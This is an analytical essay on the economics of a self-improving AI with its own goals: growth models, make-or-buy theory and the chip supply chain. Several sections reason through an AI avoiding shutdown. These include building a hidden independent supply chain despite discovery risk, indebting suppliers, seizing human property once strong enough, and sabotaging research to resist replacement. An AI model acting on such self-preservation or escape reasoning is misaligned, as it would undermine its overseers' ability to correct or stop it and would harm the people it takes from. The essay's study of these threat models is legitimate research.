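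- before intelligent machines: (*g* + α*n* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)
- afterwards: (*g* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumes that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, the economy grows 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Growth speeds up because labour grew only as fast as the population before the change, while investors can build as much of it as they want afterwards.

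Wages can rise instead of fall if there is even a small amount of work that only humans can do. Hanson's example is service that people value for the status of being served by a real person. If human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of its original weight, the economy still doubles every 27 months and wages grow about 30% a year. Whether wages rise or fall sharply therefore depends largely on what the owners of capital want to buy. An AI that reinvested everything in chips would have little use for such service.

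Hanson also considers a version in which computers take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. That transition can still be fast. Suppose jobs are ranked by human advantage, and the advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. For computers to go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three-quarters, the number of computers per person has to increase 27-fold. If the price of computers halves every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, this takes four years.

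An AI in this model would hire people at rising wages, then at rapidly falling ones, with no sudden breakthrough in between. But Hanson assumes that owners can build new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out, which probably makes the change too quick. Other assumptions make it too slow, such as holding the pace of technological progress constant when the economy grows faster.

Yudkowsky's main criticism of the model was that its intelligent machines are like cheap humans, no faster or smarter than real ones. He proposed an alternative in which the researchers who improve computers run on the computers they improve. If computing power normally doubles every eighteen months, and the researchers upgrade after each doubling, the second doubling takes nine months and the third four and a half. All later doublings would come within three years of the start, for as long as chips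 could keep improving. Hanson replied that economists already have detailed models of improving products, and that better parts for a mind are products that AIs could buy and sell. He thought Yudkowsky had left out most of what slows growth.

### What happens when AI can do every job

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do any job, including physical work, if it has enough compute. For each kind of work, let *L* be the hours that people put in, *Q* the compute that goes into it, and *c* the compute needed to do what one person does in an hour. The amount of work done is then

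*X* = *L* + *Q* / *c*

In the earlier example, *c* is 0.1 hours of compute for maintenance and 0.01 for design.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. Bottleneck work probably includes energy production, science and infrastructure maintenance. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

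As compute grows, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited. Under David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, people could do all the maintenance and leave the design to AI, but only while there are enough people to do that maintenance. Suppose, for example, that each unit of output takes ten units of design and one of maintenance, and that people supply 100 hours of work a day.

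| Compute hours a day | Hours the AI spends on maintenance | Units of output | Output lost if people stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 45 | 550 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 495 | 5,050 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4,995 | 50,050 | 0.1% |

With 10 hours of compute, complete specialisation works perfectly. With 1,000 hours, people can maintain only a small fraction of what the AI could design, so the AI has to do most of the maintenance too. If it had no robots, extra compute would not raise output above 100 units.

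People add the same 50 units in every row of the table, because 100 hours of their work always saves ten hours of compute. Once AI does part of all the bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula for output, leaving out supplementary work, becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *cH*)

where *A* is the output from an hour of compute and *H* is the number of hours people work. Human labour now simply adds to compute. The wage is *A* × *c*, the value of the compute that a worker saves, which is how the first example arrived at $0.20. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would automate their jobs. As compute grows, wages stop rising and labour's share of income approaches zero.

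Restrepo nevertheless expects people's total wages to be higher than before AI. He imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing things the old way. If they could produce more there than they add to the wider economy, an efficient economy would already have sent them. They must therefore add at least as much where they are, and competition ensures that their wages match what they add.

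The economy in the table illustrates this. Without AI, a unit of output takes eleven hours of human work, so an hour of work produces about 0.09 units. With AI, an hour of compute produces five units for $2, or $0.40 each, so an hourly wage of only $0.20 buys half a unit, more than five times as much as the worker could produce in an hour without AI.

This works only if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. People also need food and somewhere to live, which take land and energy that an AI may want. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, which take the AI only 10 joules to make. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the person's 10,000 joules.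 If the two had to bid for the same energy, the AI could easily offer more than the person could earn with it.

Restrepo acknowledges that the zone without AI would have to compete for such resources, but thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help landowners, but a worker who rents could be worse off. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who review the research on full automation, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

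Wages during the transition to this economy depend on whether AI is short of compute or skill. If AI can do the work and lacks only compute, it takes over gradually and total wages rise in the meantime. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks a skill, people who have that skill can earn a large premium until AI acquires it. Maintenance workers would be in this position if AI had excellent software but clumsy robots.

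By Restrepo's figures, the world could still be far from the bottom of the table. He puts the brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together, on a 2023 estimate, at 10^21, which would make them equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 people. The equivalence is very rough, because an AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

### Growth that feeds on itself

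Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. When AI does scientific research in his model, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β here measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, output grows 30% a year. Growth never accelerates beyond that rate, because the extra output does not make compute grow faster.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds that missing connection. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

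Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out how much faster algorithms improve when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. They multiply the effects of the links within each feedback loop, then add the results for all the loops. If the total is above 1%, progress accelerates without more human labour or other outside inputs, but if it is below 1%, progress slows unless those inputs grow.

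Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly helps researchers find new algorithms 0.4% faster. The gain also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.5%, which adds another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so progress slows down. Now suppose better AI also earns money for more chips, and this loop contributes 0.3%. The total rises to 1.1%, so a moderate change in one loop can switch progress from slowing down to accelerating.

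This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues find that so little automation is enough for explosive growth. In their simulation, which is based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the model. Automating about 13% of tasks across sectors, or 20% of hardware research, also leads to explosive growth. Hanson's model becomes similarly sensitive to automation when he lets technology improve with production experience. Steady growth is then no longer possible if machines take over 4% of labour's original weight.

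At these thresholds of 5% or 13% automation, an AI would be far from independent, because people would still do most of the work outside software. The calculations test whether progress can accelerate with a fixed number of workers, and an economy could pass that test and still collapse if the workers left. During this stage, a growing AI would probably buy a lot of human labour at rising wages, because the rest of the economy would depend on the jobs people were doing. High wages would also make it more profitable to automate those jobs. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough, so this period of high demand for workers could be short.

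Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, though it has been increasing. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and by a factor of 4 at 15%. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller.

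Below the threshold, a self-improving AI needs a growing supply of some outside input. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks. Human labour could be the bottleneck, for instance, if AI agents lacked the judgement to choose promising research ideas. More chips would not make up for that lack, and each additional chip would contribute less than the last.

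Growth models may also exaggerate what a huge number of AI researchers could achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard models assume research can always be divided among more workers, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Epoch AI considers this implausible but still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion.

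Human researchers may still be worth hiring if each additional AI researcher adds less than the last. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, AI can do research autonomously, but a laboratory gets diminishing returns from adding agents. It spends on agents first and then on people, unless AI can do all AI research without people. An AI running its own research would have the same reason to hire a person with an unusual idea if another thousand copies of itself would mostly repeat one another's work.

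### What the models assume about property

All these models describe economies in which people and AIs pay for what they use. Hanson and Restrepo also assume enough competition that workers receive the full value of what they add. A single AI with no competitors could keep most of the gain, as in the $0.02 wage example.

Owning capital would matter much more to most people than earning wages. In Hanson's model, human incomes can grow rapidly while wages collapse, provided that people keep a constant share of the capital. They might own the intelligent machines or lend the money to build them. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the compute. If an AI owned its chips and had paid off its debts, that income would belong to the AI.

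Hanson argued in 2008 that AIs would have good reason to respect human property, because they would need property rights to keep peace among themselves, and exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that protected them all. He expected limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to survive and give even unproductive people a tiny share of an immense income, which would be plenty to live on. But he doubted that future societies would enforce rights that gave almost everything to a few ancient owners. If humans owned nearly all the compute and contributed 0.1% of the work, AIs might well see them as owners of that kind.

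Yudkowsky thought AIs could exclude humans without endangering one another, because they could inspect each other's source code before making an agreement. Comparative advantage does not rule this out, because the argument covers only trading with people or leaving them alone, and an AI might also consider taking what they own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a later essay in which Yudkowsky applies this point to the European conquest of the Americas, saying that to the Europeans, Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land.

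## How an AI's incentives to buy or build would differ from a company's

Two producers who face the same prices can still differ in what they buy, for example because one can sue a supplier who cheats and the other can't. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how human companies make these choices, and their work is a useful starting point for asking what would change for an AI.

### Why companies make some things and buy others

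Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies exist because using the market has costs. In principle, a car-maker could hire a different welder for every weld at that morning's market price, but they would have to find out all the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each step. An employment contract replaces these contracts with a single agreement, in which the worker promises to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what the work will be.

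Coase then asked why one giant company doesn't produce everything. His main explanation was that as a company grows, each extra activity costs more to organise and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and machines, particularly when the activities are far apart or very different. A company therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another company.

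The economist Oliver Williamson turned this into a theory of which inputs companies buy. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) describes a transaction by its uncertainty, how often it recurs, and how much the parties must invest in things that are useful only for that transaction. Williamson thinks the investment is probably the most important of the three.

A supplier might spend $100 million on a machine that makes parts for a single customer. If the machine would fetch only $20 million from anyone else, the customer can push for a lower price by threatening to leave, because the supplier would lose $80 million if it did. The customer is also vulnerable, because nobody else can make the part. Even if many suppliers competed for the original contract, neither side can easily switch once the machine exists. Uncertainty makes this worse, because no contract covers every surprise.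 If the two deal with each other often, it may be worth having one company own both the production of the part and the business that uses it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) predicts that companies will buy generic inputs and make those that require specialised assets and are prone to serious disruption. Long-term contracts cover many of the cases in between. By 2006, economists had tested the theory more than 800 times, and the results broadly supported it.

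### What AI developers buy

AI developers in 2026 follow this pattern fairly closely. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. TSMC's factories can serve many chip designers, so no designer has to own a factory. Google designs some AI chips to suit its own software but also leaves manufacturing to others.

Anthropic's IPO filings show how much a developer can buy. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company has promised three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for the capacity they deliver even if it doesn't use it. These terms make sense in Williamson's theory, since few other customers could take over data centres on that scale if Anthropic walked away.

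Anthropic's own customers have made no such promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time, which would reduce the company's margins. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about double its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion.

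Anthropic's bills will soon be much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its purchase and lease obligations due in the year from October 2026 at $70.7 billion. That is more than twice what Anthropic would earn in a year at its first-half rate, so it needs rapid growth, more outside money or both.

Some of Anthropic's outside money comes from companies in its supply chain. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes loans for chip rent whose interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. At 9%, such a debt doubles in about eight years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue.

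Anthropic also plans to bring one stage of production in-house by setting up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This would make it less dependent on landlords, but it would still have to buy chips and electricity.

Developers also buy human work. They pay specialists such as doctors and programmers to write and grade training examples, and they still need their own engineers. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

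Customers and investors therefore pay for today's self-improvement. An AI that took over the research under these arrangements would be spending their money, and it could continue only while they were satisfied with what they got in return. The rest of this section considers an AI that has its own goals and can act on them.

### Ownership and contracts

Unlike a company, an AI agent can't own a factory, sue a supplier or borrow against property in its own name. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that AI agents have no legal identity, no system of registration, and no assets that a court could seize to pay damages.

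An AI's lack of legal accountability would make specialised inputs especially hard for it to buy. Nobody would spend $100 million building a machine for a customer who could vanish without legal consequences. Generic inputs would be much easier to buy, because a seller paid in advance doesn't need to trust the buyer. An AI could rent ordinary chips by the hour long before it could order a custom chip.

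An AI's lack of legal standing also makes building harder. A factory is large, visible and impossible to move, and an AI with no property rights could not go to court if someone confiscated the factory. The AI could work through a company whose human directors owned the factory and signed the contracts, but it would then depend on them. Some proposals would solve this problem by giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property.

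Traders managed without strong courts for centuries by keeping records of who had cheated, and an AI could try to earn a good reputation in the same way. But Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. Suppliers who suspected this would put little weight on a clean record.

Coase observed that a sales tax makes companies larger, because it applies to goods they buy from one another but not to what they make themselves. Laws that prevented AIs from making contracts would similarly push an AI towards using its own copies for any job they could handle, because it doesn't need a legal contract to get work from them.

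### Copies instead of employees

Copies could also remove some of the limits on a company's size. People can't put everything they know into words, and managers have to check that employees are working. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers may be able to give them goals that remove any temptation to shirk. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised companies into one where a few large companies operate across many industries.

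Williamson used a puzzle to explain why companies haven't all merged into one. A large company could buy its supplier, let it run exactly as before, and intervene only when that would help. The combined company would seemingly never do worse than the separate ones, so mergers should continue until only one company is left.

The arrangement fails because it depends on promises that nobody can enforce. The new owner promises to interfere only when it helps, to share the gains honestly, and to let the supplier's managers keep what they earn, but the owner now controls the accounts. The managers promise to look after machines that no longer belong to them. If both sides were copies of an AI with the same goals, neither would gain anything by breaking these promises.

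*Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues that when a computational system does the coordinating, the choice between company and market no longer exists. That seems too strong while other people own the inputs, because even a system that could perfectly plan the work of every mine in the world would need the owners' permission to carry out its plans.

AI could also reduce the cost of using the market, which includes finding prices, negotiating and enforcing agreements. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that, if so, companies may shrink, although specialised investments would still give them a reason to keep some work in-house. Coase recognised that an invention such as the telephone could make companies larger or smaller, depending on whether it reduced the cost of organising work internally more than the cost of using the market.

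If a job would cost a company $20 in management to do itself and $15 in transaction costs to hire out, and all other costs are equal, the company should hire it out. If AI cuts management to $5 and transaction costs to $10, the company should do the job itself. If management falls to $5 but transaction costs fall to $2, it should keep hiring out. An AI with its own goals differs from a company in that its management costs may fall further than its transaction costs, because its copies share its goals and its suppliers don't.

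Copies of an AI may not always want the same thing. Salib points out that an AI trained to bend metal might aim to maximise the metal that it bends itself. Its copy would then care only about the metal that the copy bends, so the two would compete for metal. Even copies with the same goal share blind spots, and an outside supplier might notice errors that they would miss.

### Waiting for suppliers

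While an AI waits for a delivery from a human supplier, it can think about something else, so it loses only what it could have done with the delivery had it come sooner. Fast thinking is therefore a weaker reason to avoid human suppliers than it may seem, even for an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person and could do eight years' worth of human thinking during a thirty-day wait.

If the AI is improving quickly, the loss from delay can be large. Suppose each month of delay makes a chip worth 10% less to the AI, but only 1% less to an ordinary company. A supplier can deliver chips in six months, while building a factory to make them would take three years. A chip from the supplier would then be worth about 24 times as much to the AI as one from its own factory, compared with about 1.35 times as much for the ordinary company.

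Impatience is therefore a reason for a fast-improving AI to buy at first, because human industry already exists and the AI's own factories don't. Once its factories are running, impatience becomes a reason to use them instead if they can fill an order in a week and human suppliers need six months. An AI with enough money might buy and build from the start, using the chips it bought to plan the factories.

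### The risk of being switched off

A company loses money when a supplier fails to deliver, but an AI may lose everything it could have achieved afterwards if a data centre's owner cuts it off. An AI therefore has more reason than a company to avoid relying on a single supplier, and perhaps to avoid human suppliers altogether.

But becoming independent also carries risks. Salib notes that an AI trying to improve its hardware might have to take many actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people a better chance of discovering the plan and limiting it.

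Suppose that each year of buying brings a 2% chance that suppliers cut the AI off, while an attempt to build its own supply chain has a 30% chance of failing because someone discovers it. If the attempt succeeds, the AI is safe. Counting only these risks, buying is safer only if the AI needs supplies for less than about seventeen years. An AI with goals that extend centuries into the future would therefore be more willing to take the early risk than one with a job to finish by next summer.

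Suppliers may also be less likely to cut the AI off if doing so would lose them money. Zinner finds that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also among its shareholders and lenders, so they would lose money if it failed. An AI might protect itself similarly by owing its suppliers large debts. Such debts would deter a supplier worried about its profits, but probably not a government worried about public safety.

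### Profit as a means

A company that pays 30% extra for chips from its own factory has to justify this to its shareholders. An AI with goals other than profit might pay the extra for secrecy or protection against shutdown. While it needed investors, it would have to behave much like a profitable company, whatever its goals. Once it could fund itself, outsiders could learn much less from its profits about what it was going to do.

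*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses a model of a competitive economy to test whether companies would keep such AIs in check by refusing to buy those that waste resources. In the model, profit-seeking companies use machines to produce both consumer goods and more machines, and each machine's software decides how to divide its output between them. The most efficient software makes just enough machines to replace those that wear out and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods.

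A small change in the software could make a machine produce slightly more machines than is efficient. If each efficient machine leaves one successor and each altered machine leaves an average of 1.01, the ratio of altered to efficient machines grows about 2.7-fold over a hundred generations. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, they pay less for the altered machines, which eventually disappear. But buyers miss small changes when they can judge a machine only by an imperfect signal of its performance.

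As the change gets smaller, the machine's advantage in multiplying shrinks, but the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster. In the model, even a slight lack of transparency therefore leaves only one stable outcome, in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This extreme result depends on machines passing their software on to the machines they build. But it means that buying and selling for profit may not keep an AI economy working for people, even if no AI plans to escape human control.

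### Trade against taking

Companies sometimes steal, but courts can fine them and imprison their managers. A court can't collect a fine from an AI that owns nothing, though people may be able to shut the AI down. If an AI became strong enough to prevent that, it might take what it needed instead of paying.

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, in reply to the claim that a vastly superior AI would have no more reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants. Ants could clean inside pipes, look for leaks behind walls and keep other insects off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for about $5 a day. A colony that can strip a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which should be enough to clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor.

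Humans can kill ants and take their dirt, but they can't force ants to clean pipes. Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what the job is or what they would get in return. An AI could tell people both. Even a creature with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it.

Grace concedes the important difference that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. She still expects people to have some niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful. The comparison with ants is less reassuring about property than about work, because people who want the ground under an ants' nest just build on it. Unlike ants, people told to move or die may fight back in an organised way.

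Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how much property an AI would seize if it had to spend resources to become stronger. He uses an economic model called a jungle, in which anyone can seize the property of anyone weaker. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1. The AI keeps increasing its strength as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra resources needed to become strong enough to seize it.

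Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly across all levels of strength. The table shows two possible costs of reaching strength *s*.

| Cost of reaching strength *s* | Strength the AI chooses | Units it takes | Cost in units | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × *s*² | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 × *s*² | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

In the first case, the AI takes everything. In the second, the stronger half of the population keeps its property, because overpowering them would use more resources than the AI would gain. The AI begins with nothing, so it can start by taking property only if the first step requires almost no resources. Otherwise it has to earn or borrow them first, so a period of honest trade would not prove that it intended to keep trading.

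Gans assumes that people can't join forces and that using strength costs nothing once the AI has it. Both assumptions make taking look easier than it would be. In his model, the AI also can't buy what people own. If it could, it would compare the price with the cost of the extra strength needed to take it, and might rob some people while paying others.

Seizing goods from a supplier also ends a trading relationship that might have been worth more. Suppose a buyer can either seize chips worth $10 million or keep trading and gain $200,000 a month. For the company that values things 1% less for each month of delay, the trade is worth $20 million, so it should keep trading. For the AI that values them 10% less, the trade is worth only $2 million, so theft looks better unless the likely punishment would cost it at least $8 million. The impatience that makes a new AI prefer suppliers to its own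 factory could also make it more willing to rob them.

### Gans on specialised helpers

Gans nevertheless concludes that an AI might never build the means to take things by force. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and makes two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

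The paperclip AI would then have the same problem that people have with it. Gans says a control problem exists when a new agent has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker possess, and is stronger than its creator. A power-seeking helper meets all three conditions. It would use every available resource, including the paperclip AI's own, to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips. The paperclip AI does better to leave the helper switched off and make some paperclips from what it can buy.

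A research helper is safer than a power-seeking AI because the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research helper wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason as the paperclip AI. Gans concludes that such AIs would improve their technology but get all their resources through voluntary trade, and that people would therefore be no worse off.

That last step is too optimistic, because an AI that outbids people for land and electricity can leave some of them worse off without taking anything by force. The assumptions are also restrictive. Salib calls them highly debatable, and Gans himself acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can learn to gain power without becoming a different agent, because it then never has to hand control to a helper.

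Gans considers whether the AI could give its helper the goal of collecting resources for paperclips and then stopping. He doubts it, because the helper could never be certain that it had enough power or that its creator wouldn't need it again, so it might keep accumulating power to be safe. This is plausible for an AI that pursues a single goal relentlessly, but less so for one that stops once there is a reasonable chance that it has finished.

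### Salib on stronger successors

Salib reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI needs specialised helpers. In his example, an AI learns to make paperclips by bending metal and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement by the original measure, but it is also a powerful rival that uses up metal the first AI wanted to bend. Using the same rewards doesn't reproduce the goals the first AI learned, and those goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

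Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk that a stronger AI would pose to it, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders.

| First ability | Second ability | Third ability | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise risk | Improve | Align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
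| Recognise risk | Align | Improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve | Recognise risk | Align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve | Align | Recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Align | Recognise risk | Improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align | Improve | Recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects the order in the first row, because he thinks recognising risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced knowledge of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Most people can follow the argument about risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved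 alignment.

Salib thinks the cases in the last two rows are less alarming than they look, because they would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon too.

In 2024, Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any say in it. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and progress had not levelled off. This doesn't refute the prediction, because companies were deciding what the AIs worked on, but it shows that AIs can help build their successors even though they can explain why a stronger AI might be dangerous.

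Salib suggests that AIs might resist improvement together, because they could show one another their code or recognise one another as copies. They might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have a second motive, since people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

That motive could also favor self-improvement. Suppose an AI expects its developer to replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals. It has a 10% chance of avoiding this if it does nothing, and a 40% chance of producing a successor that shares its goals if it tries. Trying is the better choice, even though it would probably fail. An AI under commercial pressure might therefore improve itself for much the same reason that competing laboratories do.

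If Gans and Salib are right, however, a cautious AI would have an unusual reason to trade with people. An AI that didn't dare to build a brilliant AI chip engineer could hire human engineers, who are slower but less likely to overpower it. It might also prefer faster hardware to new software. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk way to improve because it need not involve retraining, although he thinks running much faster could still change an AI's priorities. Such an AI would do less software development, which is the work it could most easily do alone, and would need more of the chips that people make.

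## Industrial evidence and forecasts: what production without humans would require

To stop buying chips from people, an AI would have to replace a long chain of companies and their workers. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) follow a smartphone processor through this chain in a study for Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. An AI chip takes much the same route until the last few steps.

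### From quartz to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first design the chip with specialised software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply about three-quarters of this software, according to the industry association SEMI (2025).

The silicon begins as quartz. In Varas and colleagues' example of a phone processor, an American company mines and refines the quartz, a Japanese company melts the refined silicon and grows it into one large crystal, and a South Korean company slices the crystal into wafers. A factory in Taiwan prints circuits on the wafers, and a plant in Malaysia cuts them up and packages the individual chips. The processor then goes to China, where workers build it into a phone. An AI chip goes into a server instead, alongside memory chips and power supplies, and technicians install the server in a data centre with its own electricity and cooling.

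The Taiwanese factory alone may need 300 different inputs, including gases and specialty chemicals, and more than 50 classes of precision equipment. The most intricate machine, made only by the Dutch company ASML, prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and very precise mirrors project it onto the wafer. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, so an AI that decided to build one would face thousands of further make-or-buy decisions. Research on the technology started in the 1980s, and chip factories began using it in production in 2018.

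People still work at every stage of production. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate how soon that could change. Lee thinks chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and need people mainly to fix machines. Packaging the chips takes more labour, and wages are an important part of its cost. Outside the factories, people run mines, cut timber, climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

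Many of these people would be hard to replace even with other people. SEMI estimates that expertise in chip-making takes a decade of hands-on experience to develop, and expects the industry to need a million more skilled workers by 2030. The article reporting these figures is by two executives at a recruitment firm, who have a commercial interest in talent shortages, but other evidence about factory know-how supports the same conclusion.

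AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that manufacturers could cut labour drastically without robots that match human abilities. Some of the tasks that are hardest to automate come up only rarely, so it matters more to automate the design and construction of the specialised machines that make products. This is a good reason to expect far fewer workers per factory, but a weaker reason to expect none, because an AI without people would have to be able to do every job, including the rare ones that a company could hire someone to do.

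### The price of doing without foreigners

Nobody has worked out what it would cost to make chips without people, but there are estimates of what it would cost a country or region to make all its own chips. Varas and colleagues estimate that if every major region built a complete supply chain large enough to meet its 2019 consumption, it would take $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion upfront and another $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and chips would cost 35% to 65% more. Tom's Hardware notes that the top of the annual range nearly equals the industry's 2019 profit of $126 billion.

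The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that depend on foreign trade and was asking the US government for subsidies at the time, so it had reasons to make complete self-sufficiency look expensive. Its *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) and SEMI give the same 35–65% range, but they seem to be repeating the original estimate.

Evertiq's *The cost of Europe's sovereignty in semiconductors is $700 billion* (2025), a machine-made summary of a think-tank report, puts the cost at $700 billion over ten years, or about $300 billion if Europe covered only the most important areas.

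The 2021 estimate is also out of date. Chip sales were $412 billion in 2019, and SEMI values the market in 2025 at nearly $630 billion. If the cost of self-sufficiency grew in proportion, the upfront investment would now be between $1.4 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Agence Europe reports that the market should exceed €1 trillion by 2030, so the cost is probably still rising.

The AI industry already deals in sums this large. Anthropic's compute commitments alone come to about $900 billion over two decades, and McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain* puts chip companies' planned spending on new factories at about $1 trillion through 2030. An AI with access to that much money could afford to become much less dependent on humans.

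An AI that greatly feared losing its suppliers might also accept the higher prices and the slower research that would follow. If chips cost 35% to 65% more, the same budget buys 26% to 39% fewer of them. Under Tadepalli's formula, AI research would then be 13% to 20% slower.

Time is a more serious obstacle. Varas and colleagues estimate that if Taiwan's chip factories closed for good, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them. That estimate covers one stage of the supply chain, and the builders would still have ASML's machines, Japanese chemicals and experienced engineers.

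Governments have not been able to buy independence in chipmaking quickly. According to BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), China aimed for 70% self-sufficiency by 2025, but in October 2025 SEMI still described it as dependent on others in key areas. The EU passed a Chips Act in 2023, but the European Commission (2026) reports that the EU still makes less than 10% of the world's chips and gets almost all of its most advanced ones from the United States and Asia.

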